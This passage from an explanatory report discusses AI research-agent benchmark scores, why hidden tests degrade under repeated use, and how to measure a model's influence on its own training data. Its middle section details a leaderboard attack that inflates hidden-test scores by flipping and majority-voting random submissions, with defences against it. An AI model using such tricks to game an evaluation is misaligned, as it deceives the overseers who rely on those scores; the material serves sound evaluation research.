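GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%, and GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

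The percentages are hard to interpret because they are measured against a theoretical best result, such as a loss of zero. No language model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If the original loss were 3.0 and the lowest achievable loss 1.5, a perfect solution would close only half of the gap. This may be one reason for the low pre-training scores. The reviewers also chose tasks that current models still found hard. Because each task is a single step, the benchmark doesn't show how much faster a laboratory would progress by using these agents.

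Scale AI plans to add tasks as models improve. To compare a future score with 29.7%, it will have to run the old and new models on the same tasks.

### Why hidden tests wear out

A hidden test gives an unbiased estimate only for a system that nobody has chosen or changed in response to the test's results. If developers use those results to decide what to try next, the system can gradually adapt to the test even though nobody sees the questions.

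Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers. The scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best set will score about 54% by luck. The developer can then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and take a majority vote on each question across all 100 sets. The vote will score about 60%, although the developer knows nothing about the subject.

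*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this kind of attack to show how someone could climb a machine-learning competition's leaderboard. With k random submissions and n questions, picking the highest-scoring one inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(log k/n). Combining the submissions that scored well inflates it in proportion to √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. An improvement loop also combines many changes that each happened to score well, although its answers aren't random.

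Their remedy is to update the displayed score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of three points, usually only one or two of the 100 random submissions would change the display, which is too little information for the vote to work. But the developer would also miss real improvements smaller than three points. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) instead describes a method that shows the developer the score on the training data as long as it roughly agrees with the hidden score. Otherwise, the developer sees the hidden score with random noise added.

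The loop can also be told only whether the test accepted each change. Ten verdicts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a loop with a fixed way of proposing changes can end in at most 1,024 different versions. On a test with 1,000 questions, the final version's score will be at most 5.9 points too high on average. For 100 verdicts the limit is 18.6 points, but it falls to 10.9 if the test accepts no more than seven changes. A test with a strict acceptance rule can therefore judge more changes before the possible error becomes too large.

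Park and Choi found that an agent could still make progress when it learned only whether the simulator had accepted each change. It reached 110.0 sign-ups on average, compared with 113.0 when it also saw the numbers. Each group had three runs, and the two groups' results overlapped. The simulator used the same visitors every time, which left no sampling noise to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how well limited feedback prevents overfitting.

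In AIDE², the outer loop reads the numerical grade of every earlier version, which makes the private data lose its value as a test faster. Keeping the outside benchmarks for the end protected them, but they too will lose value if Weco uses their results to design the next run. Eventually a developer needs new questions, which someone outside the loop has to write and label.

### Measuring a model's influence on its data

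Even a fresh hidden test doesn't measure how strongly a model affects its own training data. Developers generally can't separate a model's accuracy from its influence using data from one deployed model, so they have to vary what they deploy.

In the code-review example, randomly changing the predictions showed that each extra predicted minute adds half a minute of work. Measuring this effect with small changes takes many reviews. Suppose half of the engineers see a prediction of 12 minutes and the other half see 13. If review times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.05 takes 12,800 reviews per group. A four-minute difference between the predictions would take only 800 per group, but it would measure the average effect over a wider range, which may differ from the effect near 12 minutes. The groups also have to stay separate, because engineers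 who discuss their work could let one group's prediction influence the other group.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* uses this idea to calculate confidence intervals for a model retrained over several rounds. In each round, the developer deploys the current model along with versions that each have one parameter slightly changed. The differences in the resulting data show how the next refit depends on the current model, and therefore how much of each sampling error carries over.

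With a single parameter, let m be the change in the next refit per unit of change in the current model, and s² the sampling variance of one refit. If both stay constant, the variance after t rounds is

s²(1 + m² + m⁴ + … + m^(2(t−1)))

For the code-review tool, m is 0.5, so the sum approaches 4/3. If one refit has a standard error of 0.3 minutes, the 95% margin grows from ±0.59 to about ±0.68 minutes. With m = 0.9, it would grow to ±1.35 minutes.

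This interval covers the model that retraining would have reached after the same number of rounds with unlimited data. That model may not yet be the stable one. If the tool started by predicting 40 minutes, its prediction after five rounds would still be 0.875 minutes from the stable prediction, which is more than the margin of ±0.68. The developer therefore has to add a bound on the remaining distance. The method can also narrow the interval by combining a model's labels with a smaller number of true ones, but model judges can replace only some of the true labels.

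The calculation requires retraining to be a contraction and needs one extra deployment per parameter in every round. That is feasible for a price or a loan cutoff, but not for a language model with billions of parameters. A developer could instead run two copies of the loop that differ in one setting, such as the share of generated text in the training data, and compare them on a reference evaluation. This would show the effect of that setting, but it would require a second training run. If both copies' outputs reached the same users or websites, each copy would also affect the other's data, and the comparison could understate the effect.
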